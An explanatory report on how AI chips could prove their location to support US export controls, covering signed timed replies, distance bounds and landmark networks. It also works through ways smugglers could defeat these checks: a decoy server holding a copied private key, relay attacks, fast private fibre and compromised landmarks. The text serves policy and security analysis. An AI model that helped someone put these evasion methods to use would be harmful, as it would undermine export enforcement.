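# Private-key extraction and the security of location attestation in AI chips

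## How does an AI chip prove where it is, and what does its private key do?

Location attestation lets a computer chip give a distant party evidence of where the chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number, the chip signs it with a private key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply cannot have come from far away.

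Interest in the method comes mainly from export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), point out that officials have no accurate and reliable way of learning where those chips end up. The report compares three kinds of technique that might help. A chip could work out its own position from GPS to within about 3 to 100 metres, but GPS signals reach the inside of a data centre poorly, and researchers have faked them with equipment that cost about $200. A chip could instead report the network addresses, wifi stations or phone masts around it, but these cost even less to fake. The third technique, timing a signed reply, locates a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending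 on the algorithm, but Brass and Aarne prefer it because it is much harder to fake.

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who has studied chip smuggling for IAPS, explains location verification using the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The chip could be in a data centre in Johor, at the southern tip of the peninsula, and the landmark, a trusted server at a known place, could be about 300 km away in Kuala Lumpur.

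### Keys, signatures and certificates

The chip holds a private key, which is a very large secret number. A matching public key is easy to compute from the private key, but no existing computer can feasibly compute the private key from the public one, so the chip's maker can give the public key to everybody. The chip signs a message by computing another number, the signature, from the message and the private key. The landmark can then use the public key to check that the signature fits the message, without seeing the private key.

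In Schnorr's signature scheme, everyone uses the same starting point G on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. The private key is a number x, and the public key is the point Q = xG, meaning G added to itself x times. To sign a message m, the chip picks a random number k and computes R = kG. It then puts R and m through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number, to get e, and computes s = k + ex (the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit). The signature is R together with s. The landmark computes e itself and checks whether sG = R + eQ. For a genuine signature, both sides equal kG + exG. A forger without x would have to find a matching s from public values alone, and nobody has found a feasible way to do that. Chips more often use a related scheme called ECDSA, which has more complicated algebra but relies on the same kind of secret.

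The number x is the only thing the chip needs for that test that no one else has. The test does not check the chip's silicon, serial number or network address, so any machine that holds x can produce signatures that the landmark cannot distinguish from the chip's own. The random k must also stay secret, since anyone who learns the k used in a single signature can solve for x.

A valid signature shows that the signer knows the private key behind Q, but not whose key it is. The maker therefore issues a certificate, a short statement that Q belongs to a particular genuine chip, signed with the maker's own private key. The landmark then needs only the maker's public key in advance. Makers usually arrange the keys in layers. The chip receives a permanent device identity key at manufacture. This key certifies an attestation key, which signs the day-to-day reports. Each report is an attestation,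 a signed statement that proves a device's identity or state (such as the firmware it is running) to a remote party.

Brass and Aarne only sketch how this would work on an AI chip. A follow-up design, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and published without named authors, adds detail after interviews with seven academics. In this design, the maker issues the certificates during manufacturing, and the chip stores them in a Trusted Platform Module, a component designed to protect secrets. If regulators also keep a registry of chips, the certificate links each location reading to one chip and its history of owners.

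### One check, step by step

A single check on the chip in Johor runs as follows.

1. The landmark generates a random number of, say, 256 bits, the challenge. It notes the time and sends the challenge to the data centre.
2. An ordinary processor in the same server, the host CPU, receives the challenge and passes it to the AI chip. Most AI chips cannot run the network protocol themselves.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its attestation key and gives the signature to the host, which sends it back with the certificates.
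4. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives.
5. The landmark checks the certificates against the maker's public key, and the signature against the chip's public key and the challenge it sent. If either check fails, it throws the timing away.
6. If both pass, the landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Each challenge must be new and unpredictable. If the landmark reused a number or sent a guessable one, a nearby machine in Kuala Lumpur could store the chip's signature over that number and replay it immediately. With a random 256-bit number, no signature over it can exist before the clock starts.

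The landmark also has to time the same message that the chip signs. If it checked a signature when the connection opened and then timed an unsigned ping, it could confirm that the chip had responded and that some machine was nearby, but not that the chip itself was nearby. The follow-up design describes authentication and timing as separate stages, so whoever builds the system has to link them. Under that design, the host CPU should relay the AI chip's signed messages and never generate its own, and it must have no way to copy the chip's credentials. Newer products that put the CPU and the AI chip side by side help a little, because they limit how far apart the two can be.

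### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to reach the signer and come back, so

D ≤ (RTT ÷ 2) × 200 km/ms

where D is the distance from the landmark to the signer and RTT is the round-trip time in milliseconds. If the reply takes 10 ms, the signer is within 1,000 km of Kuala Lumpur. Mainland China begins roughly 2,000 km to the north, and a reply from there would need at least 20 ms.

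Brass and Aarne write the formula with the one-way time. The follow-up design estimates this as half the round-trip time, with the stated assumption that speeds are equal in both directions. Estimating where a chip is depends on that assumption, but the upper bound on its distance does not, because each leg takes at least D/200 milliseconds no matter how slow the other is.

The bound is loose. Johor is only 300 km from the landmark, and light in fibre would make the round trip in 3 ms. Routers, detours and signing account for the other 7 ms. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to the circle's radius. The landmark could subtract a typical signing time, but then a chip that signs faster could appear to be inside the circle when it is actually outside.

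Internet traffic also takes indirect routes. Brass and Aarne describe a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a straight-line distance of about 7,500 km. They also give an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. For 356 ms, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km, which excludes nowhere on Earth. A fast reply rules places out, but an official can only treat a slow one as a reason to look more closely.

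Signals can also travel faster than 200 km per millisecond. That figure holds for fibre, but radio and laser links run closer to 300, and at that speed a 10 ms reply shows only that the signer is within 1,500 km. Nobody can beat this larger bound. But when Brass and Aarne applied it to real ping times, it looked likely to fail to clear many honest chips, perhaps more than half.

Their worked case has a landmark in Osaka and a chip that a Japanese company has bought. If the chip is in Tokyo, the one-way time is 4.665 ms and the bound is 933 km, which leaves China outside the circle. North Korea is partly inside it, though Brass and Aarne think so fast a reply from that country's isolated network extremely unlikely. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the time is 24.24 ms and the bound 4,848 km. That circle takes in much of China, so the check fails to clear the chip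 and an investigation can start. (Ping tools normally report the round trip. If these figures are round trips, both circles shrink by half and both verdicts stand.)

More landmarks shrink the possible area, because each has its own circle and the signer must be inside all of them. A second landmark in Singapore, just across the strait from Johor, might get its reply in 2 ms, which would place the signer within 200 km of Singapore whatever Kuala Lumpur measured. Extra landmarks also compensate for one that has a bad connection or that an attacker has taken over. The follow-up design has each landmark ping the chip about 20 times and keep the lowest result, since congestion can only add delay. It also has the landmarks ping one another to learn how delay relates to distance in their region, and then fits a curve that about 95% of the observations stay under. This makes the circles considerably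 smaller, but the limit is now statistical, and about one observation in twenty breaks it. As evidence for such methods, the design cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks.

Export controls distinguish between countries, so a landmark only needs to show that the chip is not in a forbidden one. Its circle, the area the chip must be in, can be large as long as it doesn't reach a forbidden country. Brass and Aarne estimate that a few landmarks each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, with denser coverage near China and Russia. They estimate that the full network would need several dozen landmarks and cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

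Location is harder to verify near borders. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and confining a chip to a circle that small requires a reply in under a millisecond, so the landmark would have to be very close to the chip. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is more than enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

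### Two claims in one reply

When the landmark in Kuala Lumpur accepts a reply after 10 ms, the timing is evidence that whatever signed the reply is within 1,000 km, and the use of the chip's private key is evidence that the signer is this chip.

The claim about distance rests on physics, apart from the dispute over fibre and radio. The claim about identity holds only if nobody else has obtained a copy of the chip's private key since it was created, which none of the landmark's measurements can test. Without a copy, a smuggler who moves the chip to Shanghai gains nothing by leaving an ordinary machine in Johor to forward the messages, because each challenge still has to travel to Shanghai and back, and the landmark times the whole trip. But if the machine in Johor has a copy of the key, it can sign the challenges itself, and the landmark's records will look the same as if the chip had never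 moved.

Brass and Aarne explicitly assume that the chip can keep its private key secret from adversaries, which they describe as the usual condition for any remote attestation. Their report is mostly about geolocation, and they leave the cryptographic part to later work, including what keys to use, where to store them and which protocol should use them.

The follow-up design develops the protocol more than the protection against tampering. It calls for tamper-resistant firmware, but its discussion of physical attacks includes little more than the claims that the defence relies on secure hardware features and that server-side timestamps and encrypted connections make tampering less worthwhile. Timestamps and encryption help against altered software, but not against a second device with the same key, because that device can open a valid encrypted connection and answer a challenge that the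 server times accurately. Neither document estimates the cost of copying a key.

### Smuggling, the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The American nonprofit C4ADS traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The same article cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. Investigators can document far less smuggling than analysts estimate. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, calls the known diversion insignificant.

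The US Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify the location of AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected that the requirements were untested and might be unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could certainly track its chips, but never put that in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia did not confirm it.

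The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips that go abroad. As of early December 2026, it is close to passing but is not law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to enter the annual defence package, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

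That wording does not require timed, signed replies. A U.S. House of Representatives draft of July 2025 listed "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server as one option, beside periodic audits and company certifications. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds similar options in the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The bill also states that it does not require a kill switch or geofencing, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page that supports it. Commerce could in principle require only inspections. The case for pings is that they are cheap and hard to evade. However, a chip in a crate cannot reply, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing checks reveal little during shipping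 and warehousing.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced, on its own initiative, that it will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells). Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia will also keep checking chips in person at customers' sites. It has not given a start date for the requirement or the exact method of checking location (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026).

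More is public about how the software checks a GPU's identity. Nvidia's technical introduction describes a small program on the host that collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs these measurements using certificates that lead back to Nvidia. A remote Nvidia service then compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. The introduction does not describe a timing step, but press reports do. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites Reuters, the software estimates location from the communication delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an internet address can be located.

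It is therefore unclear whether the GPU signs the same reply that Nvidia times. If they are separate messages, a smuggler might not need the key to fake a chip's location. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips, including the H100, but offers signed attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The hardware does not seem to be the obstacle, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration of timed location checks on H100s.

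## What can an attacker do with a copied key that other tricks cannot do?

Someone who copies a chip's private key can answer location checks in one country while the chip works in another. Suppose a company registers an AI chip at a data centre in Johor, copies the key into an ordinary server there and ships the chip to Shenzhen, China. The server is now a decoy, a device in a permitted place that answers challenges for a chip elsewhere.

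### A decoy in Johor and a chip in Shenzhen

When a landmark in Singapore sends a challenge, the decoy signs it with the copied key and adds the chip's certificates, which are not secret. The signature and certificates pass the landmark's checks. The reply takes 2 ms, so the signer is within 200 km of the landmark.

The chip itself could not have replied so quickly. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so light in fibre needs at least 26 ms for the round trip, and routers and signing would add to that. Even a radio or laser link at 300 km per millisecond would need more than 17 ms.

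| Landmark | Reply from the decoy in Johor | Fastest possible reply from the chip in Shenzhen, by fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2 ms: signer within 200 km | 26 ms: signer within 2,600 km |
| Kuala Lumpur | 10 ms: signer within 1,000 km | 25 ms: signer within 2,500 km |

The landmarks have measured the decoy's distance correctly, but that distance is wrongly attributed to the chip. More landmarks would only locate the decoy more precisely. A stricter time limit would not help either, because the company can put the decoy in the rack where the chip is supposed to be, and an ordinary processor can sign in less than a millisecond.

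The decoy can also sign anything the chip could sign, such as a report that it is running approved firmware. How long this works depends on which key the company copied. An attestation key works until the landmark requires a new one. With the device identity key, the decoy can certify new attestation keys itself for as long as the maker's certificate remains valid.

The chip in Shenzhen is not involved in this. Its owner blocks its traffic to the landmarks, and the two sites need no connection. One cheap server could also hold the keys of a whole fleet. If a landmark pinged each of 10,000 chips 20 times a day, the server would have to produce 200,000 signatures a day, or two to three per second. However, 10,000 chips with identical timings might look odd.

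### What each diverted chip requires

Brass and Aarne call for a unique secret key in every chip. A key copied from one chip lets an attacker answer only for that chip, so a company that diverts a server with eight GPUs has eight keys to copy, and one that diverts a cluster of 10,000 has 10,000. How much work this adds depends on the method. If a software flaw exposes the key, repeating the attack on the next chip may take almost no effort. If the attack needs a laboratory, each chip requires time on the equipment.

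The chip also has to survive the extraction. If a laboratory destroys the chip to read its key, the smuggler can fake the chip's location but no longer has a chip to use. If the method ruins half the chips, the smuggler has to buy two for every one that runs in Shenzhen. Ruined chips are also hard to explain, because the follow-up design would make owners report events such as resale and decommissioning, and an owner whose chips keep failing is likely to be questioned. However, the laboratory can be anywhere. A key is only a number, so a team in China could copy it after the chip arrives and send the copy back to Johor, as long as the company has some excuse for the days when nothing answered the location checks.

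A class-wide secret, meaning one that many chips share or that can certify many chips, would remove both limits. Suppose every chip of one model derived its private key from its serial number and a secret common to the model. An attacker could destroy one chip to get the common secret, then compute the key of any other chip without touching it. Stealing the maker's certificate-signing key would have a similar effect, because the attacker could generate a new key pair and certify that it belongs to the chip now in Shenzhen. A verifier with a registry of each chip's public key could detect the new pair, because it would not match the chip's entry, but could not detect a key computed from the common secret, because that is the chip's real key.

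### Chips that need a licence to run

The decoy keeps the authorities from becoming suspicious. It is even more useful if the chip stops working when nobody can verify its location. Brass and Aarne call this region locking. A milder version would limit some of the chip's abilities, such as the speed of its links to other chips, until the owner had resolved the question of its location.

One way to build such a lock is an operating licence, a signed permission for one chip to run for a limited time. Suppose the licence lasts a week. The decoy passes the location check in Johor and receives the licence, and the company forwards it to Shenzhen. The chip there checks the authority's signature, finds its own serial number and a valid date, and keeps working. Forwarding could take hours, since nobody times it.

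The chip could require a licence that contains a random number it has just generated. That would stop the company from reusing an old licence, but not from using the decoy. The company would read the number off the chip in Shenzhen and send it to Johor, where the decoy would include it in the next request. Encrypting the licence for the chip would not help either, because the decoy has the key that decrypts it.

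A better lock would have the chip do the timing. The chip would send a random number to a landmark and refuse to run unless a signed reply came back within, say, 10 ms. The copied key would not help an attacker in Shenzhen, because the reply needs the landmark's signature and the exchange with Singapore takes at least 26 ms. But the chip would need a clock that its owner could not slow down, and the owner controls the power supply and everything else around the chip. Brass and Aarne warn that precise timekeeping on the chip creates its own security problems.

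### Tricks that leave the key in the chip

Without a copy of the key, the smuggler has to get each signature from the chip in Shenzhen and deal with the resulting delay.

Anyone can delay a chip's replies, even without a copied key, but this only makes the chip look further away. An attacker can still fool a system that estimates the chip's position by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A system that only checks whether the chip could be in China is much less exposed, because it can set a hard time limit and refuse to clear any chip that replies too slowly, as Brass and Aarne recommend. VPNs and proxies also make the chip look further away, because they lengthen the route.

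A smuggler can get a faster connection by leasing dark fibre, cable that telecom companies have laid but do not use, which avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. Brass and Aarne estimate the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or about $7,800 to $117,000 a month for a line between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk. At the same rates, 2,600 km would cost between $160,000 and $2.4 million a month, though many chips could share the line.

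Whether the fibre helps depends on how the landmark converts time into distance. Suppose the landmarks around Singapore have used pings between each other to estimate that local traffic rarely covers more than 120 km per millisecond. A reply from Shenzhen over a perfect private line takes 26 ms, or 13 ms each way, which the landmark converts to 1,560 km. A circle of that radius around the landmark does not reach China, so the chip passes. If the landmark used the physical limit of 200 km per millisecond, the same reply would give 2,600 km and the chip would fail. Speeds estimated from ordinary traffic are therefore unsafe when a smuggler can use a faster line. Such attacks remain possible under the follow-up design, which relies on their cost and on secondary checks, such as tracing the route, to deter them.

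In a relay attack, a machine in Johor forwards each challenge to the chip in Shenzhen and returns the chip's real signature. This takes at least 26 ms plus the signing time, so the attack works only if the landmark accepts replies that slow. How slow a reply the landmark must accept depends partly on how much honest chips' signing times vary.

Suppose honest chips in Johor need 2 ms for travel and 1 to 6 ms to sign. To pass them all, a landmark must accept replies that take up to 8 ms. If a smuggler can get a distant chip to sign in 1 ms, the reply has 7 ms left for travel, 5 ms more than the honest chips need. At 100 km per spare millisecond, the chip could be 500 km further away. Shenzhen would come within reach only if signing times varied by about 24 ms. Nobody seems to have published how long AI chips take to sign a challenge, or how much that time varies. A limit below 26 ms would still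 reject relays from Shenzhen, but if signing times vary widely, it would also reject many honest chips. Near a border such as Gdańsk's, 1 ms of variation uses up the whole margin.

For this reason, *Security of Distance-Bounding* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2017), a survey of protocols that use reply times to limit distance, excludes those that time a signature. In its example, a smart token takes 100 ms to respond. A variation of 0.1% is 0.1 ms, which at the speed of light is an error of about 15 km (the survey prints 30,000 km, apparently a slip in the units). The survey's preferred protocols have three phases: the two sides set up their cryptographic material, exchange single bits against the clock, and then do the slow checking. The timed phase needs hardly any computation, so there is little variation to exploit. On an AI chip, the bits would have to come from inside the chip. If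 an outside component held these bits, the owner could place that component in Johor.

**Letting the host answer.** If the landmark times a reply that the host can produce alone and accepts the chip's signature later, the smuggler can leave the host in Johor, keep the chip in Shenzhen and forward the signatures without having to do so quickly. This is the cheapest of these tricks when it works, but it fails if the landmark times the chip's own signed reply.

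An attacker who controls a landmark can make it report any time they choose. Brass and Aarne cite work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the apparent position by about 700 km.

If the test only checks whether the circles rule out China, controlling one landmark could be enough to defeat it. Suppose the attacker controls the landmark in Singapore and has it report 2 ms for a chip in Shenzhen. The honest landmark in Kuala Lumpur measures 25 ms or more, which gives a circle with a radius of at least 2,500 km that also contains Johor. The two results are consistent, and together they place the chip near Singapore. Extra landmarks protect against this only if several must independently rule out China, or if somebody notices that the delay measured by an honest landmark has become much longer. The follow-up design would use a method that tolerates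 a fraction of bad landmarks and run the landmark software in protected environments that can prove it is unaltered.

Of these tricks, taking over landmarks is the best alternative to copying keys. It works over any distance and covers any number of chips after a single intrusion, without extracting any keys. But the attacker has to keep access to a well-guarded server for as long as the chips are in China, while a copied key requires no further break-in.

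### What distance-bounding research says about shared keys

Researchers have studied timed replies since the early 1990s, when Brands and Chaum proposed distance-bounding protocols. Most of this work concerns door cards, car keys and contactless payments, where the distances are in metres. Researchers call the device that proves its distance (here, the AI chip) the prover and the device that measures it (here, the landmark) the verifier.

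In *distance fraud*, a dishonest prover acts alone and pretends to be closer than it is. It would have to send the correct reply before the challenge arrived, which it cannot do if the challenge is unpredictable.

In *mafia fraud*, an attacker relays messages between the verifier and an honest prover that is far away. Avoine and colleagues trace the idea to a 1976 puzzle by John Conway, in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters by post and forwards each one's moves to the other. Gerhard Hancke later relayed the signals of a contactless card over 50 metres. Cryptography does not stop the attack, because every message is genuine, but the messages take longer to arrive because they travel farther.

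In *terrorist fraud*, a dishonest distant prover helps an accomplice near the verifier. This most closely resembles the smuggler's case, but the usual definition excludes handing over the key. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) states that the help must not give the accomplice any advantage in future attacks. The same paper lists *impersonation fraud*, in which a prover acting alone pretends to be another prover. The decoy in Johor commits this kind of fraud against a landmark.

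The condition makes some sense for door cards, because an employee might help a friend get in once but hesitate to give the friend a permanent copy of the card. Kılınç and Vaudenay (2018) argue in *Formal Analysis of Distance Bounding with Secure Hardware* that the condition is still artificial, because a dishonest prover can always give its key to somebody nearby and no protocol can prevent that. In chip smuggling the condition has no justification, since the same company owns the chip and the decoy and loses nothing by copying the key from one to the other. Protocols that resist terrorist fraud under the usual definition therefore offer no protection against a copied key.

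Kılınç and Vaudenay's solution is to hide the key from the prover's owner. They add a third party to the model, a piece of hardware that the owner holds but cannot tamper with and that runs only its assigned program. They prove that a protocol in this model resists terrorist fraud exactly when it resists mafia fraud with the hardware alone as the prover. The designer therefore has to treat the owner and all the owner's other equipment as part of the hostile network between the landmark and the chip. Hiding the key is necessary but not sufficient, because a protocol is still open to attack if it lets the host do anything that affects security.

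The proof assumes that the hardware never leaks the key. Kılınç and Vaudenay acknowledge that a side-channel attack could break this assumption, but argue that the assumption is more reasonable than trusting a dishonest owner not to share a secret. That seems right, but it leaves the protocol with no defense once the key is copied, so its security depends entirely on how well the chip protects the key.

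### Could a cleverer protocol do without the key?

Even if keys are the weak point, an ordinary protocol cannot replace them by proving a chip's position from timing alone. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that no such protocol can securely use a device's position as its only credential. Several cooperating attackers can always convince the verifiers that a device is at a point P, even if none of them is there.

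The attack is easiest to follow on a line. Suppose P is halfway between landmarks in Kuala Lumpur and Singapore, with one accomplice 100 km from P on each side. A signal covers 100 km in 0.5 ms.

1. A message from Kuala Lumpur reaches the northern accomplice 0.5 ms before it would reach P.
2. The northern accomplice forwards it to the southern one, 200 km away. It arrives 1 ms later, which is 0.5 ms after it would have reached P. The northern accomplice also waits 1 ms before using it.
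3. They do the same in the other direction with messages from Singapore. Both accomplices now have every message exactly 0.5 ms later than a device at P would.
4. Each works out the reply that a device at P would give, and sends it to the nearer landmark. The accomplice is 0.5 ms closer to that landmark than P is, so the reply arrives exactly on time.

With more landmarks, the attackers place one accomplice in the direction of each landmark, all at the same distance from P. No two accomplices are further apart than twice that distance, so the forwarded messages always arrive in time. The attack does not need much computing power, and it succeeds no matter how complicated the protocol is, because the accomplices run the honest device's program slightly late. Step 4 is possible only because the program contains no secret. If the reply required a key the accomplices lacked, they could not compute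 it.

A chip smuggler would rarely need such an arrangement, since putting one machine in Johor is easier than putting several around it. The result still matters because it shows that better clocks, more landmarks or a more elaborate exchange of messages cannot replace the secret.

Chandran and colleagues did find an exception, which assumes a limit on how much data the attackers can store. The landmarks broadcast so much random data that the accomplices cannot keep or forward enough of it, and only a device at P receives all the streams at the right moment. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues (2010), in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography*, consider this assumption hard to justify in practice. They tried quantum messages instead, which nobody can copy, so an accomplice seemingly must either keep a message or pass it on. This works if the attackers share no entangled particles beforehand.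 Such attackers pass a single round with a probability of at most about 0.89, and 40 rounds in a row with a probability below 1%. But attackers who share enough entanglement can break any such scheme.

Both papers mention another way to avoid the impossibility result, which is to give the device a secret. Chandran and colleagues note that verifiers could hand out tamper-proof hardware that contains a secret and cannot be cloned. Buhrman and colleagues describe a proposal by Adrian Kent in which the device shares a key with the verifiers. An AI chip with a well-protected private key already follows this approach, so the result does not apply to it as long as the key stays in the chip.

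### Is key extraction the central threat?

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, treat extraction as the main weakness of ping-based checks and note that an adversary with physical access could extract the keys. They propose recognising GPUs by their hardware behaviour instead. There is a good argument for their emphasis. Of the technical tricks, only a copied key gets a chip in Shenzhen past a system that times the chip's own signature, uses the physical speed limit and has honest landmarks. A copied key can also keep a chip running if that chip needs licences.

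But smugglers have cheaper options than defeating the location check, and at present they hardly need them. In December 2025, Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* described Nvidia's location software as an optional installation. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* adds that the software has no kill switch or other means of disabling a chip remotely. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell export-controlled H100s, according to Transformer, and TechInformed describes American prosecutions over alleged attempts to smuggle at least tens of millions of dollars' worth of H100s and H200s. Smugglers had no reason to copy a key because the chips had no compulsory location check.

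Even where checks are compulsory, a smuggler can choose not to answer them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* raises the possibility that saboteurs might disable the part of the chip that communicates with landmarks. Sabotage would be unnecessary, though, because standard firewalls block the pings unless the owner lets them through. The owner could also report the chip as broken and scrapped. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds abroad makes not answering riskier for companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but less so for a front company that plans to disappear after delivering the chips.

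A chip that stops reporting creates a problem for the attacker only if somebody acts on it. Brass and Aarne list such chips among the things a regulator should look into, and an inspector could go to Johor and ask to see the chip. That visit would expose a decoy too, but a decoy gives the inspector no reason to come. This advantage is small if the authorities are slow to investigate, or can do little to a chip that has already reached China.

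A Chinese company can also avoid smuggling by renting chips in Johor and using them over the internet. The chips are where their certificates and reply times place them, so every check gives the right answer. The follow-up design explicitly treats this as outside its scope and requiring other enforcement. Renting does not suit everybody, since the provider can cut a customer off, and a military laboratory may not want to run its work on machines in another country. But a company that only wants to train a model seems to have little reason to copy thousands of keys instead.

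Key extraction is therefore not the main way around export controls today. It would become the main technical threat to location checks if regulators imposed serious consequences when a chip fails to respond, most obviously by requiring chips to stop working without a fresh licence. The Chip Security Act, as it stands, does not require this, so a smuggler would have reason to copy a key only if an unresponsive chip would cause more trouble than copying the key.

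## Who would try to extract keys, and what would it be worth to them?

Those most likely to extract keys are smugglers who expect to move many chips and governments that want the chips for themselves. They differ in how much they can spend and how much they fear discovery, so a chip that is secure against a cautious company may not be secure against a state laboratory.

### Three classes of adversary

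Aarne, Fist and Withers divide attackers into three classes in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (Center for a New American Security). They use "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism on a chip, including an ordinary company evading a regulation. Brass and Aarne apply the same classes to location checks in their report for IAPS.

*Minimally adversarial* attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. Brass and Aarne's example is American technology companies under domestic regulation. They describe the resources of this class as low. Many such companies could afford a good laboratory, so the description presumably reflects how much a company would risk. It would gain little by cheating and could lose a lot. Basic security is enough against this class, and even GPS might be enough.

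*Covertly adversarial* attackers will spend a lot of money but still want to stay hidden. The examples are international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments, such as Huawei. Brass and Aarne think stopping them requires exceptionally secure software or hardware.

*Openly adversarial* attackers, such as rogue states and their intelligence agencies, will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. Brass and Aarne call for "provably secure" software or hardware against them, a standard that no complicated chip has probably yet met.

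Most published schemes for verifying location by timing replies assume a much weaker opponent than a smuggler. According to Brass and Aarne, researchers developed most of them for cloud storage, where the concern is a minimally adversarial provider that breaches its contract by moving customers' data abroad to save money.

Chip smugglers mostly look covertly adversarial, but they may not fear discovery for long. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre. The smuggler used the installed chips to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up online, while investigators can need years to uncover what it did. The owners can abandon the company once the chips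 have left.

A copied key is most useful to a smuggler who wants to keep smuggling chips. With a decoy in the data centre using the copied key, the Malaysian company could have kept passing location checks and ordered another 2,400 chips.

Openly adversarial states do not fit their definition perfectly either. Such a state may not fear punishment, but it still has to hide that it has copied a key, because the maker can revoke a key it knows to be stolen. If the state's chips need fresh licences to run, discovery could stop them working.

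### How much can each attacker do?

The three classes describe motives as well as means. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, has a finer scale for means alone. It defines five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. RAND then asked security experts how likely an operation at each level was to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack. The three methods that matter most for keys are breaking a device's physical protection, compromising a supplier that has access to the information, and bribing an insider.

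| Level | People and time | Budget | Breaking hardware protection | Compromising a supplier | Bribing an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| OC2: lone professionals | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| OC3: crime syndicates, insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
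| OC4: ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | $10 million | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

The budgets exclude what the attacker already has, which at OC4 and OC5 includes extensive infrastructure, legal cover and access to communications networks. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

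A minimally adversarial company might have the money for an OC4 operation but never consider one. Covert smugglers probably fall around OC3, unless a government helps them. Openly adversarial states are at OC4 or OC5, depending on how much they want the chips.

RAND's percentages for breaking hardware protection are probably too low for a chip's owner. Its experts were considering the theft of AI models from a company by an attacker who starts outside the building. They counted a method as feasible only if the attacker could also carry out any other attacks it required, such as getting to the device, and was willing to run the risk. A company that has bought a chip already has the device and can open it on its own premises.

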